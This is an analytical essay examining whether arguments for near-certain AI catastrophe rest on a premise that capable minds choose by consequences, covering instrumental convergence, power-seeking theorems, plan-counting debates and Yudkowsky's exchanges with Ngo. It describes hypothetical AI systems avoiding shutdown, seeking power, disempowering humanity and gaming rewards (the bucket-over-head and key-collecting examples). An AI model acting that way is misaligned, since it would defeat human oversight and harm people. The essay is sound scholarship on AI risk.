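# Is competent general cognition necessarily consequentialist? The premise behind high-confidence arguments for AI catastrophe

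## What is the charge of overclaiming, and what is the reply?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some means, such as resources and survival, serve most final goals, so many different agents would pursue them. Writers on artificial intelligence use it to explain how a machine could come into conflict with people even if nobody meant it to be hostile. A machine whose only aim is to prove theorems can always use more computers, and it can't prove theorems once someone switches it off.

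Some of these writers go much further and predict with near-certainty that a superintelligent AI, one that far surpasses humans in science, strategy and everything else, would kill or permanently disempower humanity if companies built it with anything like present methods. Critics call this overclaiming, which means asserting a conclusion with more confidence than the stated premises support. They say the forecasters stretch a modest thesis, that power is useful for most goals, into a prediction about what machines will do. One reply is that the forecast rests on a different premise, that anything able to solve hard, open-ended problems must choose its actions by their consequences.

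Many of the critics take the danger seriously. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), agrees that superintelligence brings "a significant chance" of human extinction. He does not share the near-certainty of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, partly because he thinks designers might make a superintelligence humble and cautious. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), calls misalignment (AI systems acting on aims their developers did not intend) a real risk, but denies that anyone can show from first principles that it is inevitable "or even probable". The dispute is therefore about how probable catastrophe is, and what would justify an estimate.

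### What "high-confidence" means

Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has studied the problem for two decades. *The Problem*, an introduction to the subject that MIRI posted on its website in February 2025, reports that MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of human extinction at "upward of 90%". This estimate applies "in the absence of an aggressive near-term policy response", so it would no longer apply if a government halted development.

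For comparison, the same document quotes two figures from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field. He once suggested a 10% chance over the next 20 years, and in April 2024 he put the risk at more than 50%. Either number would justify alarm. But moving from 50% to 90% means moving from even odds to nine to one, which requires evidence that is nine times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not.

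The higher the probability of catastrophe someone claims, the more their argument has to prove. Somebody who puts the risk at 20% need only show that catastrophe is a serious possibility, and the usefulness of power provides much of the support for that. An estimate above 90% also requires showing that the combined probability of all the good outcomes is less than 10%.

### Instrumental convergence in three strengths

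The standard statement of the thesis, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), makes two claims in a single sentence. The first is that attaining several "instrumental values" would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. The second, which Bostrom introduces with the word "implying", is that these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

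Bostrom's first example is self-preservation. In many scenarios, an agent with a goal that lies some way in the future can act on that goal later if it still exists, so it has a reason to stay in existence even if it places no value on its own survival. Bostrom hedges this conclusion, saying that such agents would care about survival "to some degree" and "under a fairly wide range of conditions". He is similarly careful about a second example, an agent's reason to keep its present goals from changing, and he lists exceptions to it. An agent might, for instance, change its goals to become a partner whom others can trust. Stephen Omohundro, whose 2008 papers Bostrom credits as pioneering, had also left room for exceptions when he described such drives as tendencies present "unless explicitly counteracted".

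In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) splits Bostrom's sentence into two claims. The first, Goal Realization, is that certain things would help an agent achieve its goals, for most goals and in most situations. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Thorstad points out that the first does not guarantee the second, because agents have more than one goal. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

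Thorstad then adds a still stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which says that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue such values so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity. The everyday cases show how much stronger this is. Nearly everybody wants to be paid, but few people would commit a serious crime for money, and hardly anyone seeks control of the world. Thorstad maintains that the leading arguments do not establish the catastrophic claim, which a forecast of human disempowerment requires.

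| Version | What it claims | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Realization | Power would help with most goals | Whether agents will seek it |
| Goal Pursuit | Many intelligent agents will seek it | How much they will seek, and at what cost to others |
| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | Many will seek it to the point of disempowering humanity | How likely "likely" is |

Bostrom did have a reason for moving from what is useful to an agent to what it will pursue. By "intelligence" he means roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would serve its goals and to act accordingly. So the 2012 paper did contain a premise about how minds choose, in its definition of intelligence. But Thorstad could be excellent at means-ends reasoning and still leave the bank alone. Somebody would also still have to show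 that a machine which cures diseases or runs companies must be intelligent in Bostrom's sense, with its skill at planning determining what it does.

### Choosing by consequences

That way of choosing is usually called consequentialist cognition. The entry *Consequentialist cognition* on Arbital, a reference site about mathematics and AI alignment, defines it as selecting policies "on the basis of their predicted consequences". An agent that chooses this way does X because it predicts that X will lead to Y, and it prefers Y to the alternatives.

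The entry spells out the parts with a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that cares only about the number of paperclips in the world. Suppose someone predicts that this machine would make itself more intelligent if it could. The prediction takes several things for granted:

- **A forecast.** The machine can work out what would follow from improving itself and what would follow from not doing so, and it expects more paperclips in the first case.
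- **A preference over outcomes.** It ranks futures by how many paperclips they contain.
- **A search over actions.** It compares the things it could do now and carries out the one that it predicts will lead to the most paperclips.

Because forecasts are uncertain, the agent needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better. It can then weight the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results for every available action and take the action with the highest total. Decision theorists call this maximising expected utility. The search for an action can run forwards or backwards. A chess program searches forward from the possible moves to the positions they produce. A person planning a trip often works backwards from the destination, asking what each step would require, until they reach something they can do today.

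Chess programs are consequentialist only about chess. According to Arbital, the distinctive feature of human intelligence is the ability to follow a chain of events from one domain into another. For example, a good move wins a game, which wins a tournament, which brings prize money, which pays for a rental car, which gets somebody to the supermarket for milk. A machine that could follow such chains would begin to be a consequentialist about the real world.

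Consequentialism in this sense has little to do with the ethical theory of the same name, which holds that the right act is the one with the best results, usually for everyone. A chess program chooses moves by their consequences without using any moral theory. A person who thinks lying is wrong whatever the results also chooses by consequences when looking up which train will arrive in time.

Consequentialist cognition also differs from behavioural wanting, which means reliably steering towards an outcome despite obstacles, whatever goes on inside the system. MIRI uses "goal-oriented behavior" in much the same way. An AI shows it by persistently changing the world to produce a specific long-term outcome, and doesn't need human-like desires or emotions to do so. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which finds another way to win if an opponent blocks its plan.

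Stockfish makes forecasts, but Arbital describes systems that get a similar effect without forecasting and calls them pseudoconsequentialist. Natural selection, for example, has no model of the world, yet it produced spiders that weave webs that catch prey. The difference shows when circumstances change. When humans invented birth control, natural selection did not immediately adjust.

Unrestrained consequentialism is a much stronger notion. It means pursuing outcomes with no other motive or limit strong enough to rule out harmful means. An example from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay on when AI systems would have reason to seek power shows the difference. An employee could hack into her company's payment system and steal about $10 million, with a 50% chance of getting away with it. She wants money in the behavioural sense, because she turns up to work for it and would look for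 another job if the company failed.

Suppose that she leaves the payment system alone. Perhaps only the odds deter her, and she is an unrestrained consequentialist in an unfavourable position who will steal when the odds improve enough. Or perhaps she would refuse even if she were certain to succeed, because she is unwilling to lie and steal. Carlsmith calls this unwillingness "inhibition". As long as the payment system stays secure, her employer cannot easily tell which explanation is right by watching her work.

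Near-certain forecasts of catastrophe are usually about the unrestrained kind of agent. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), the AI researcher Steven Byrnes says that unless someone invents new techniques, he expects superintelligence to be "happy to lie, cheat, and steal" whenever that serves its ends, and indifferent to whether anyone lives or dies. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* notes that "goal-directed" covers both this kind of agent and much milder ones. Practically every resource is of some use to an agent that maximises utility, so a large class of goals becomes deadly. Somebody who wants everything to be red and somebody who wants everything to be a cube could agree to make red cubes, but they would come into conflict once there was too little energy for both projects. Showing that weaker kinds of goal-directedness are also dangerous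 would take a separate argument.

### The charge and the reply

Amodei has made the charge most prominently. By his account, the pessimists argue that developers train an AI to reach many goals in many environments, that gaining power helps in all of them, and that the AI therefore learns a general tendency to seek power and applies it to the real world. He objects that they mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for "definitive proof". He says one of the argument's hidden assumptions is that AI models pursue one narrow goal in a "clean, consequentialist manner".

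Similar complaints come from people who have themselves argued that AI may seek power. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, says the argument "tends to move quickly" from abstract properties such as coherence and consequentialism to instrumental convergence, and from there to the assumption that a rational AI would try to take over the world. He admits that he left the idea too vague in some of his own earlier work. He writes that an AI may have some incentive to seek power and still have stronger reasons overall not to. Thorstad finds the same looseness in several recent papers, which define instrumental convergence as the claim that certain subgoals are useful for most final goals. That claim is only Goal Realization.

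Put together, the charge runs as follows:

1. The arguments that forecasters give for instrumental convergence support the claim that power would be useful for most goals.
2. Their forecast requires that a superintelligent AI would very probably pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity.
3. The claim about usefulness does not establish the claim about pursuit, because an agent may have other motives, or limits on what it will do.
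4. The forecasters are therefore more confident than their stated premises allow.

Those who reply by pointing to minds can accept the third step. They deny that the first describes their case. Their own argument goes like this:

1. Any system able to solve hard, open-ended problems in a world full of surprises must choose its actions by their consequences. (MIRI calls long-horizon problem-solving "essentially the same thing" as goal-oriented behaviour.)
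2. A superintelligent AI would be able to solve such problems, since that is what makes it superintelligent.
3. With present methods, developers would very probably fail to give it preferences that people could live with.
4. A system that powerful, choosing by consequences and preferring other outcomes, would take control from humanity because control would serve those preferences.
5. Humanity would therefore very probably lose control of its future, and probably its life.

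Instrumental convergence still has a place in the fourth step, but the first step is now meant to show that machines will act on their incentives. A commenter on *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a long response to Amodei's essay, objected that what Amodei called a hidden assumption was "actually a carefully argued conclusion". This correction is fair if the argument exists, because a critic who finds an argument weak should say so rather than call its conclusion an assumption.

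Not every defender relies on the premise. The same response to Amodei states that consequentialism "is also not required", on the grounds that an AI that followed virtue ethics or a set of rules would also conclude that it is good to become more powerful. Others argue that the danger lies in the set of plans that would succeed at a very hard task, whatever kind of mind carries them out. Turner (2026), in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, answers that nobody can predict a bad outcome without some assumption about which plans an AI will tend to select. If he is right, the defenders who state a premise about minds are at least stating something the forecast needs.

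### Answering the charge or moving it

The charge of overclaiming could still be right even if the reply correctly identifies the premise behind the forecast. If forecasters have always relied on a claim about capable minds, then critics who attack only the usefulness of power have criticized the wrong premise. But whether the forecasters are entitled to 90% depends on how well they can support that claim.

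To answer the charge, defenders need grounds for expecting unrestrained consequentialism in particular, and their fourth step requires those grounds to leave very little doubt. Behavioural wanting is not enough, because a system that reliably steers towards outcomes may also have an inhibition that rules out harmful means, as the employee may. The fourth step succeeds only if no such inhibition is strong enough to hold.

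The charge would still apply if the evidence supported only a weak version of the premise while the forecast used a strong one. Showing that a system steers towards outcomes does not show that it does so without restraint, just as showing that something would be useful to a system does not show that the system would pursue it. Invented figures can illustrate the effect on the forecast. Suppose somebody is 95% sure that a particular superintelligent system would choose by consequences, 95% sure that in that case it would prefer outcomes people do not want, and 60% sure that if both are true nothing would restrain it. Multiplying these gives a 54% chance of an unrestrained system with the wrong preferences, which is a terrible risk but far below 90%. With the first two figures unchanged, the third would have to exceed 99.7% for the result to reach 90%.

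A defender might also count a system as competent only if it lets nothing stand between it and its goal. That would make it true by definition that competent minds are unrestrained consequentialists, but it would leave open whether the machines that companies actually build, including ones that do years of skilled scientific work, are competent in that sense. A forecaster would need to be as sure of this as they previously had to be of the original premise.

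## How far does instrumental convergence get without a premise about minds?

Instrumental convergence alone could justify a near-certain forecast of catastrophe if almost any superintelligent agent would take power from humanity, whatever its goals and however it made decisions. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to state the thesis precisely enough to test this, and some have proved theorems about it. The theorems establish much weaker claims, and each assumes something about how the agent chooses.

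### Adding misaligned goals

The usual informal argument also relies on the claim that developers will fail to give AI systems the goals they intend. Thorstad calls this the argument from misalignment. It starts from the premise that humanity will soon deploy a wide range of misaligned agents, and adds that these agents would probably pursue things like power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

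Thorstad objects that "misaligned" is too broad. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, because nobody wanted it to have that goal, but it would have no obvious reason to overthrow anyone. The argument requires goals that are more seriously wrong. An agent might care far too little about the harm of disempowering people, which Thorstad calls catastrophic underweighting. Or it might value something else so highly that the amount it could realistically get would outweigh that harm, which he calls rapid swamping. An agent with neither fault could want power and still refuse to take it by force, just as Thorstad would like more money but would not rob a bank.

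Thorstad accepts that training goes wrong in smaller ways. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. But these were simple systems, and Thorstad doubts that such errors grow into catastrophic ones as systems understand more. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would infect everyone alive with tumours to speed up research if it were superintelligent and its sole aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

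That exchange is weak evidence about behaviour. A chatbot that can explain why mass infection is wrong has shown that it knows some morality, but people who expect catastrophe agree that a superintelligence would know plenty about morality and doubt that it would care. Still, Thorstad is right that somebody who is 90% sure of disaster needs a reason to expect severe misalignment, and the bucket and the keys do not provide one. Any such reason would have to include a claim about which motives training produces and how strong they are, which is a premise about minds.

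### Counting reward functions

A more ambitious approach is to prove that most goals favour seeking power. The best-known result is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021). The paper uses a standard model from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. The model has a finite number of states, actions that move the agent from one state to another, and a reward function that assigns a number to every state. An optimal policy is a rule for acting that collects as much reward as possible.

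A small example from a follow-up paper, by Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, shows how the counting works. In the video game Pac-Man, the player is about to meet a ghost. If he goes left, the ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can end the game with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose that the three possible endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 points, and that nobody knows which ending is worth what. There are six ways to assign the values:

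| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Go left and die |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Go left and die |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Go right and survive |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Go right and survive |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Go right and survive |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Go right and survive |

Four of the six reward functions favour staying alive, though none includes a fear of death or a wish for power. Survival leads to two endings and death to one, so the most valuable ending more often requires survival. With 99 kinds of fruit, survival would be best under 99% of such reward functions.

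To generalise this, Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The power of a state *s* is

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here V\* is the total reward that an agent starting in *s* could collect by acting optimally, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. The formula subtracts R(*s*), the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer affect it. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit when the agent is very patient. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. If the agent can instead stay where it is or move permanently to one other state,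 its current state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

The theorem then compares two actions, going left and going right. If the options open to the agent after going right include a copy of those it would have after going left, with the states relabelled, then under some conditions on how the states connect, at least as many ways of reassigning the rewards favour going right as favour going left. If going right also offers something extra that could be worth having, strictly more of them favour going right. A related result covers agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Shutdown is a single state with no exit, so under most reward functions such an agent has a reason to avoid it whenever it has several other places to end up.

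### What the count leaves out

Turner and colleagues acknowledge limits on what this theorem can predict. They proved it for optimal policies in fully observable worlds with a finite number of states, and they point out that learned policies in complicated environments are rarely optimal. Their "most" counts every reassignment of the rewards equally, although a footnote concedes that some may be more likely than others in practice. They only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at other agents' expense, and they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

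Thorstad first objects that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, while a forecast of catastrophe needs to show that AI systems will pursue the disempowerment of humanity. If an AI were already trying to disempower people, the theorem would answer the suggestion that they could simply switch it off, but it does not show that the AI would try. The theorem's notion of power does not show this either, since an agent has more power in that sense whenever it is better placed to achieve its goal, even if the goal is to save the whales.

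He also asks what would happen if designers replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can move between freely but never leave. By the theorem's reasoning, most reward functions would then favour entering Dreamland. In the Pac-Man example, replacing death with ten kinds of harmless idling gives twelve possible endings, and the best one is a form of idling in ten cases out of twelve.

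Few people would rely on this as a safety measure. A sophisticated agent would presumably see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same and value them alike. But that objection relies on what the agent cares about rather than on a count of states, because the number of distinct outcomes depends on which differences matter to the agent. If ten ways of idling should count as one, then perhaps the thousands of ways of staying switched on should not count as thousands either.

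Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged versions of them. An agent that values being shut down at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will choose shutdown, even though most rearrangements of its values would have it do something else. The rearrangements might still show that the agent was lucky to turn out as it did, and that other agents from the same process would turn out differently, but Thorstad thinks this depends entirely on the process. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he does not think he could easily have had those values the other way round. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but does not make him more likely to commit one.

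Thorstad is surely right about himself. Whether the same is true of an AI depends on how closely its values match what its developers intended. Someone who thinks developers have little control over an AI's goals will find the rearranged values less far-fetched than Thorstad does, while someone who expects a superintelligence to learn morality well will agree with him. The theorem can't settle this because it doesn't model training.

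### Caring about actions or about outcomes

Turner and Tadepalli later replaced the requirement that the agent be optimal with a property they call retargetability. Roughly, a decision procedure is retargetable from death to survival if, for every parameter setting that leads it to choose death, swapping some of the parameters gives a setting that leads it to choose survival. Many procedures qualify, including ones that learn by trial and error and one that picks an ending at random. A "stubborn" procedure that chooses death whatever its settings does not qualify.

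"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" suggests that better algorithms will tend to be more retargetable. Its main example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a player explores a temple full of traps. DQN, an early deep-learning system, never got out of the first room, so no change to its rewards could have sent it to fetch a sword from another room. Go-Explore, a later system, explored well, and changing the value of the items could plausibly change where it went. Developers want systems they can direct at many different tasks, and the paper argues that this flexibility leads a system to preserve its options under more of the possible targets.

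However, an example in the same paper shows how much depends on what the agent's preferences are about. The player in *Montezuma's Revenge* has five possible moves: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose he will die unless he starts by climbing down the ladder. If the agent is rewarded for the opening move itself, most ways of assigning the rewards favour one of the four moves that lead to death. If it is rewarded for the situations it ends up in, most favour climbing down, because a living player can reach far more situations than a dead one.

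Both calculations use the same game with the same dangers, but they give opposite predictions. Only an agent that chooses its moves for their later consequences tends to preserve its options. The mathematics assumes that the agent chooses this way, which is very close to the premise about consequentialist cognition. Turner and Tadepalli say that systems retargetable only over actions are less worrying, but also "less practically useful". If they are right, the pressure to build useful systems might produce the kind of agent that the theorem describes, but this would need a separate argument.

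### What random desires predict

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to study an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are completely unknown. He grants for the sake of argument that they are a random sample from all possible desires, and asks what a rational Sia would probably do.

Like Thorstad, Gallow separates what would help an agent from what it will pursue, since pursuing something has downsides, such as the time it takes and the risk of failure. He thinks the common phrase that an AI "will be incentivised" to gain power hides this difference. He calls this a motte-and-bailey, in which people defend the easy claim that power would help an AI and then use the harder claim that the AI will pursue it.

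He goes on to show that, for any two courses of action in a one-off decision, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. Some regularities do appear when Sia has more than two options or makes a series of choices:

- She is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In one of his illustrations with three options, the probabilities are about 38%, 33% and 29%.
- In many decisions, she is more likely to keep her present desires than to change them.
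- Other things being equal, she is more likely to make choices that give her further choices later.

Gallow finds no general tendency to seek resources, technology or survival. He also stresses that one action can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People who pick a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes even the second regularity, that rational agents tend to preserve their goals.

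The bias toward further choices can nevertheless be strong enough to make Sia's choice almost certain in some situations. Suppose she may take a prize on any of 100 days, and the game ends when she takes one. One plan takes the prize on the first day, and the other 99 begin by waiting. If all the plans are equally likely, she will wait on the first day 99% of the time, by the same calculation as in the Pac-Man example.

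But it does not amount to a drive to survive. In another of his examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she lives, she faces the same choice again. Because roulette leads to more choices, if Sia makes a plan at the start and sticks to it, she is much more likely to pull the trigger than to play safe. It is also not obvious that wiping out humanity would give her more choices, since other people force many decisions on her.

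A reader of Gallow's earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, pointed out that his result about pairs is limited because it compares whole plans, while convergence is about how plans begin. If 100 plans are equally likely to be best and 99 of them start by improving technology, Sia will almost certainly start that way, even though no single plan is more likely than another. Gallow replied that the number of such plans counts in their favour and their unpredictability counts against them, and that he did not know which would matter more in the reader's example.

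The answer also depends on Gallow's assumption that how much Sia likes one possible world is independent of how much she likes another. Real agents probably value similar worlds similarly. Small changes would then lead only to worlds they like about as much as the present one, so the ability to make large changes is worth having even if the number of options stays the same. Gallow's model leaves out this reason for wanting technology or resources, so it probably makes convergence look weaker than it is.

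### A more sympathetic analysis

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to defend the part of the instrumental convergence thesis that is right. He treats power as the ability to bring about a wider range of results. Since results are often uncertain, he works with lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. His agent has random goals, maximises expected utility and must choose between two situations.

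If one situation offers every lottery that another does, and more besides, the agent is more likely than not to choose the first. It might be indifferent, because the additional lotteries may be no use to it. If the larger situation expands what the agent can do in every direction, the agent will choose it with probability 1. Tarsney suggests that extra money, energy or computing power might come close to this, because they help with nearly any aim. An agent offered an expansion in every direction would also accept some risk of a bad outcome to get the extra power, provided the risk was small enough.

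Most real choices involve giving something up, however, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of random agents in every case. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first situation lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally probable. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the first situation, where its chance of success is 100% instead of 5/6. An agent that only wants to bring about one outcome prefers the second, where its chance is 1/2 instead of 1/3. We therefore can't say which situation offers more power, in a sense that predicts what agents will do, without knowing something about their goals.

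These difficulties shrink as the available power grows. Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as anything else for every agent that maximises expected utility. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that convergence could be quite predictive of how AI systems behave when they have a good chance of total control, unless they can already expect very good results or would have to give up too much in the attempt. It would be much less predictive in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for such control.

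This is the best support in the formal literature for taking the thesis seriously, and a defender of a high-confidence forecast could reasonably say that a superintelligence would be in exactly the position where it applies. But Tarsney's definition of an agent includes the premise about minds, that agents maximise expected utility. He calls this assumption "undeniably" substantive and is sceptical of the argument that any sufficiently optimised agent must satisfy it. If an agent can also have preferences about its own actions, such as a strong aversion to seizing power, he expects that no goal would be certain to attract it. Convergence might still hold as a tendency among agents we know nothing about, because an aversion to power would be no more likely than a love of it. But he offers no argument that future AI systems will have random or nearly random goals.

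He also notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any toppings another suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. Even then, they may not destroy one another. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give the example of a state that seeks power but does not destroy its competitors, perhaps because it cares at least modestly about the people living in them.

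### Counting plans instead of goals

Some defenders think the focus on goals is misplaced. Zack Davis, who writes about AI and rationality, has said that instrumental convergence is a fact about the space of possible plans and has nothing to do with AI psychology. Rob Bensinger of MIRI gave a fuller version of this argument in 2023. He imagines a plan picked at random from all the plans anyone could write down, weighted by length. All we know about the plan is that it would accomplish a task far beyond present human abilities, such as simulating a whole human brain on a computer at high speed. Bensinger expects that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone.

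Bensinger argues that such a plan has to change the world a great deal and overcome whatever gets in its way, and that few ways of doing this happen to leave people unharmed, even if nobody wrote the plan with hostile intentions. He therefore thinks the danger comes from the task and the thinking it requires, whatever kind of agent does the thinking. If he is right, the argument needs no premise about minds, and most of the objections to random goals no longer matter.

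Turner, whose doctoral research produced the power-seeking theorems, published a rebuttal in January 2026. He argues that a prediction of disaster needs a premise about how an AI picks its plans, not that advanced AI is safe.

Instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals, while Bensinger claims that most plans that achieve a very hard goal are dangerous. Turner calls Bensinger's claim success-conditioned convergence. An agent could have a harmless goal even if nearly all the plans that would achieve it were dangerous, so evidence for one claim is not automatically evidence for the other.

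Turner next separates what an agent can do from what it does. He pictures himself in a long hallway with apples at one end and bananas at the other, each behind a one-way door. No plan will get him both fruits in the few minutes he has, whatever his psychology. The building fixes the options and the trade-off between them. Whether he goes for the apples, the bananas or neither depends on him. He calls whatever makes this choice in an AI the plan-generating function. It takes the possible plans and returns the one the AI will carry out, and it reflects the system's goals, habits and search methods.

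People who say that the danger is in the task are, in his view, quietly assuming a particular function of this kind, one that selects for success and nothing else. To show this, he adds a safety constraint and supposes that it correctly identifies dangerous plans. The AI will now choose only safe plans, and will succeed less often if the safe ones are less reliable. Turner calls the difference the alignment tax:

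alignment tax = (chance of success without the constraint) − (chance of success with it)

Suppose the best plan has a 90% chance of working but would kill millions of people, while the best safe plan has a 60% chance. The tax, meaning the drop in the chance of success from choosing the safe plan, is 30 percentage points. Its size depends on the world and may be very large for some tasks, but whether the AI would accept it to avoid the deaths depends on the AI. At one extreme, a task such as torturing everyone forever has no safe version, so the danger lies in the task. At the other, safe plans work just as well as unsafe ones, so any danger must come from the system that chooses the plan. Bensinger's example falls between these extremes.

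Weighting plans by length does not avoid the problem, because it is one way of distributing probability over successful plans, and an AI that hates lying would distribute it differently from an AI that hates people. A list of plans has no consequences until something chooses from it, so Turner's conclusion is logically hard to reject.

Bensinger's observation may still matter a great deal in practice. Suppose that 1,000 plans would succeed at some task and that 990 of them are dangerous. An AI generates these plans at random and has a filter that rejects 95% of the dangerous ones and none of the safe ones. About 50 dangerous plans and 10 safe plans remain, so the plan it carries out will be dangerous about 83% of the time. The filter would have to reject 99.9% of the dangerous plans to bring this down to 9%. If dangerous plans are that common, ordinary caution is not enough. But the calculation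 also relies on the AI generating plans at random. An AI that started from the ways people usually solve problems might rarely generate the dangerous ones.

A commenter on Turner's essay made a related point with an analogy to gas. If two equal containers of gas are connected by an open sliding door, someone who closes the door will practically never trap more than 55% of the particles on one side. A good first explanation is that very few arrangements of the particles are so lopsided. In principle, a device could sort the particles by tracking each one and opening and shutting the door fast enough, but nobody explains the usual result by the psychology of the person at the door. Similarly, a real attempt might have gone wrong mainly because safe plans are scarce, even though a sufficiently careful planner could have avoided the failure. The commenter argued only that Turner had not shown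 that AI is unlike the gas, and did not claim that the two are alike.

Turner allows for a weaker claim, the conjecture that optimising an AI hard for success will by default produce a plan-generating function that selects dangerous plans, largely because unsafe plans are so common. On this view, the prevalence of unsafe plans influences the AI through training. Developers reward systems that succeed, and companies have reasons to deploy the ones that succeed most often. If dangerous plans regularly work where safe ones fail, both pressures will favour systems that use them.

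How far this goes depends on the alignment tax in the tasks developers use for training. An AI learning to fix software or prove theorems can usually succeed without harming anyone, so rewarding success need not teach it that harm helps, though it may teach it to cheat. If there is an alignment tax, it is largest in projects like Bensinger's brain simulation, which nobody can set as a training exercise thousands of times. Anyone making a confident forecast therefore has to explain how a system trained on easier problems will choose when it faces a problem with few safe solutions, and they can't work that out by counting plans.

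## Do those who expect near-certain catastrophe accept this as their premise?

Yudkowsky accepts a version of the premise, though a more cautious one than the reply made on his behalf. The fullest record of his view is a series of Discord conversations in September 2021 with Richard Ngo, a more hopeful alignment researcher. Soares moderated, and MIRI later published the transcripts.

### What Yudkowsky told Ngo

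Ngo suggested that people might build an AI that understands the world far better than they do but is much less inclined to act on that understanding. For instance, it might write plans for humans to read and never carry them out. Yudkowsky replied that asking for a planner that isn't consequentialist is like asking for "nonwet water", because a plan is a path through time to some outcome, and something has to select it for where it leads. He asked Ngo to imagine a system that plans only for hypothetical situations. If it were given the real world as its next hypothetical, he said, it would be very dangerous, although nothing inside it had changed. Soares remarked that some listeners would still see a difference between describing a plan and executing it. Yudkowsky agreed there was a difference, but thought a single line of code could remove it.

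So Yudkowsky thinks that hard planning involves choosing by consequences. But the earlier reply says that any system able to solve hard, open-ended problems *must* choose this way, and he objected to that kind of wording. When Ngo summarised him as saying that an AI capable of very difficult tasks "will need to be able to" search in a general and flexible way, Yudkowsky answered that "very very little is universally necessary over the design space". His claim was about the first such systems that developers are likely to find. He compared them to a machine that drives red cars. Somebody could in principle build one that couldn't drive blue cars, but the first one that training produced would probably be able to drive both.

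He also named possible exceptions. For example, an AI might prove the ABC conjecture, a hard problem in number theory, by combining a huge store of shallow patterns with a deep search, without understanding mathematics as generally as people do. He wasn't sure this would work, but his model of intelligence didn't rule it out. Even so, he knew of no theorem whose proof would stop other people from building dangerous AI.

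Ngo argued that getting from consequentialism to extinction also requires assuming that no unexpected development in AI will make the idea of consequentialism less relevant. Yudkowsky said he had already allowed for that when he talked about a "miracle", his word for a favourable surprise that his model doesn't predict. He put the chance of a miracle saving humanity at less than 10%, and said much of this was because people were so unprepared to take advantage of one.

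That last remark changes what his confidence depends on. Suppose, with invented figures, that a forecaster sees a 30% chance of some such surprise and a 25% chance that humanity would make good use of it. The chance of survival is then 7.5%. This forecaster is only 70% sure of their picture of AI, yet puts the chance of catastrophe above 90%. The forecast now also depends on the claim that people would waste three out of four such surprises. That claim is about governments and companies, and it needs its own evidence.

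### A request to readers

Yudkowsky asked readers of the transcripts not to call any claim his "MAIN idea" or "KEY POINT", and instead to report it as his reply to a particular question. His reason was that people get stuck in different places, so he argues for different things depending on the listener. He wrote that the sticking points used to be instrumental convergence, the possibility of superintelligence, and the orthogonality thesis, which says that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goal. By 2021 most of the people he was arguing with were stuck on other points. He told Ngo that he talked so much about consequentialism because people had got stuck there.

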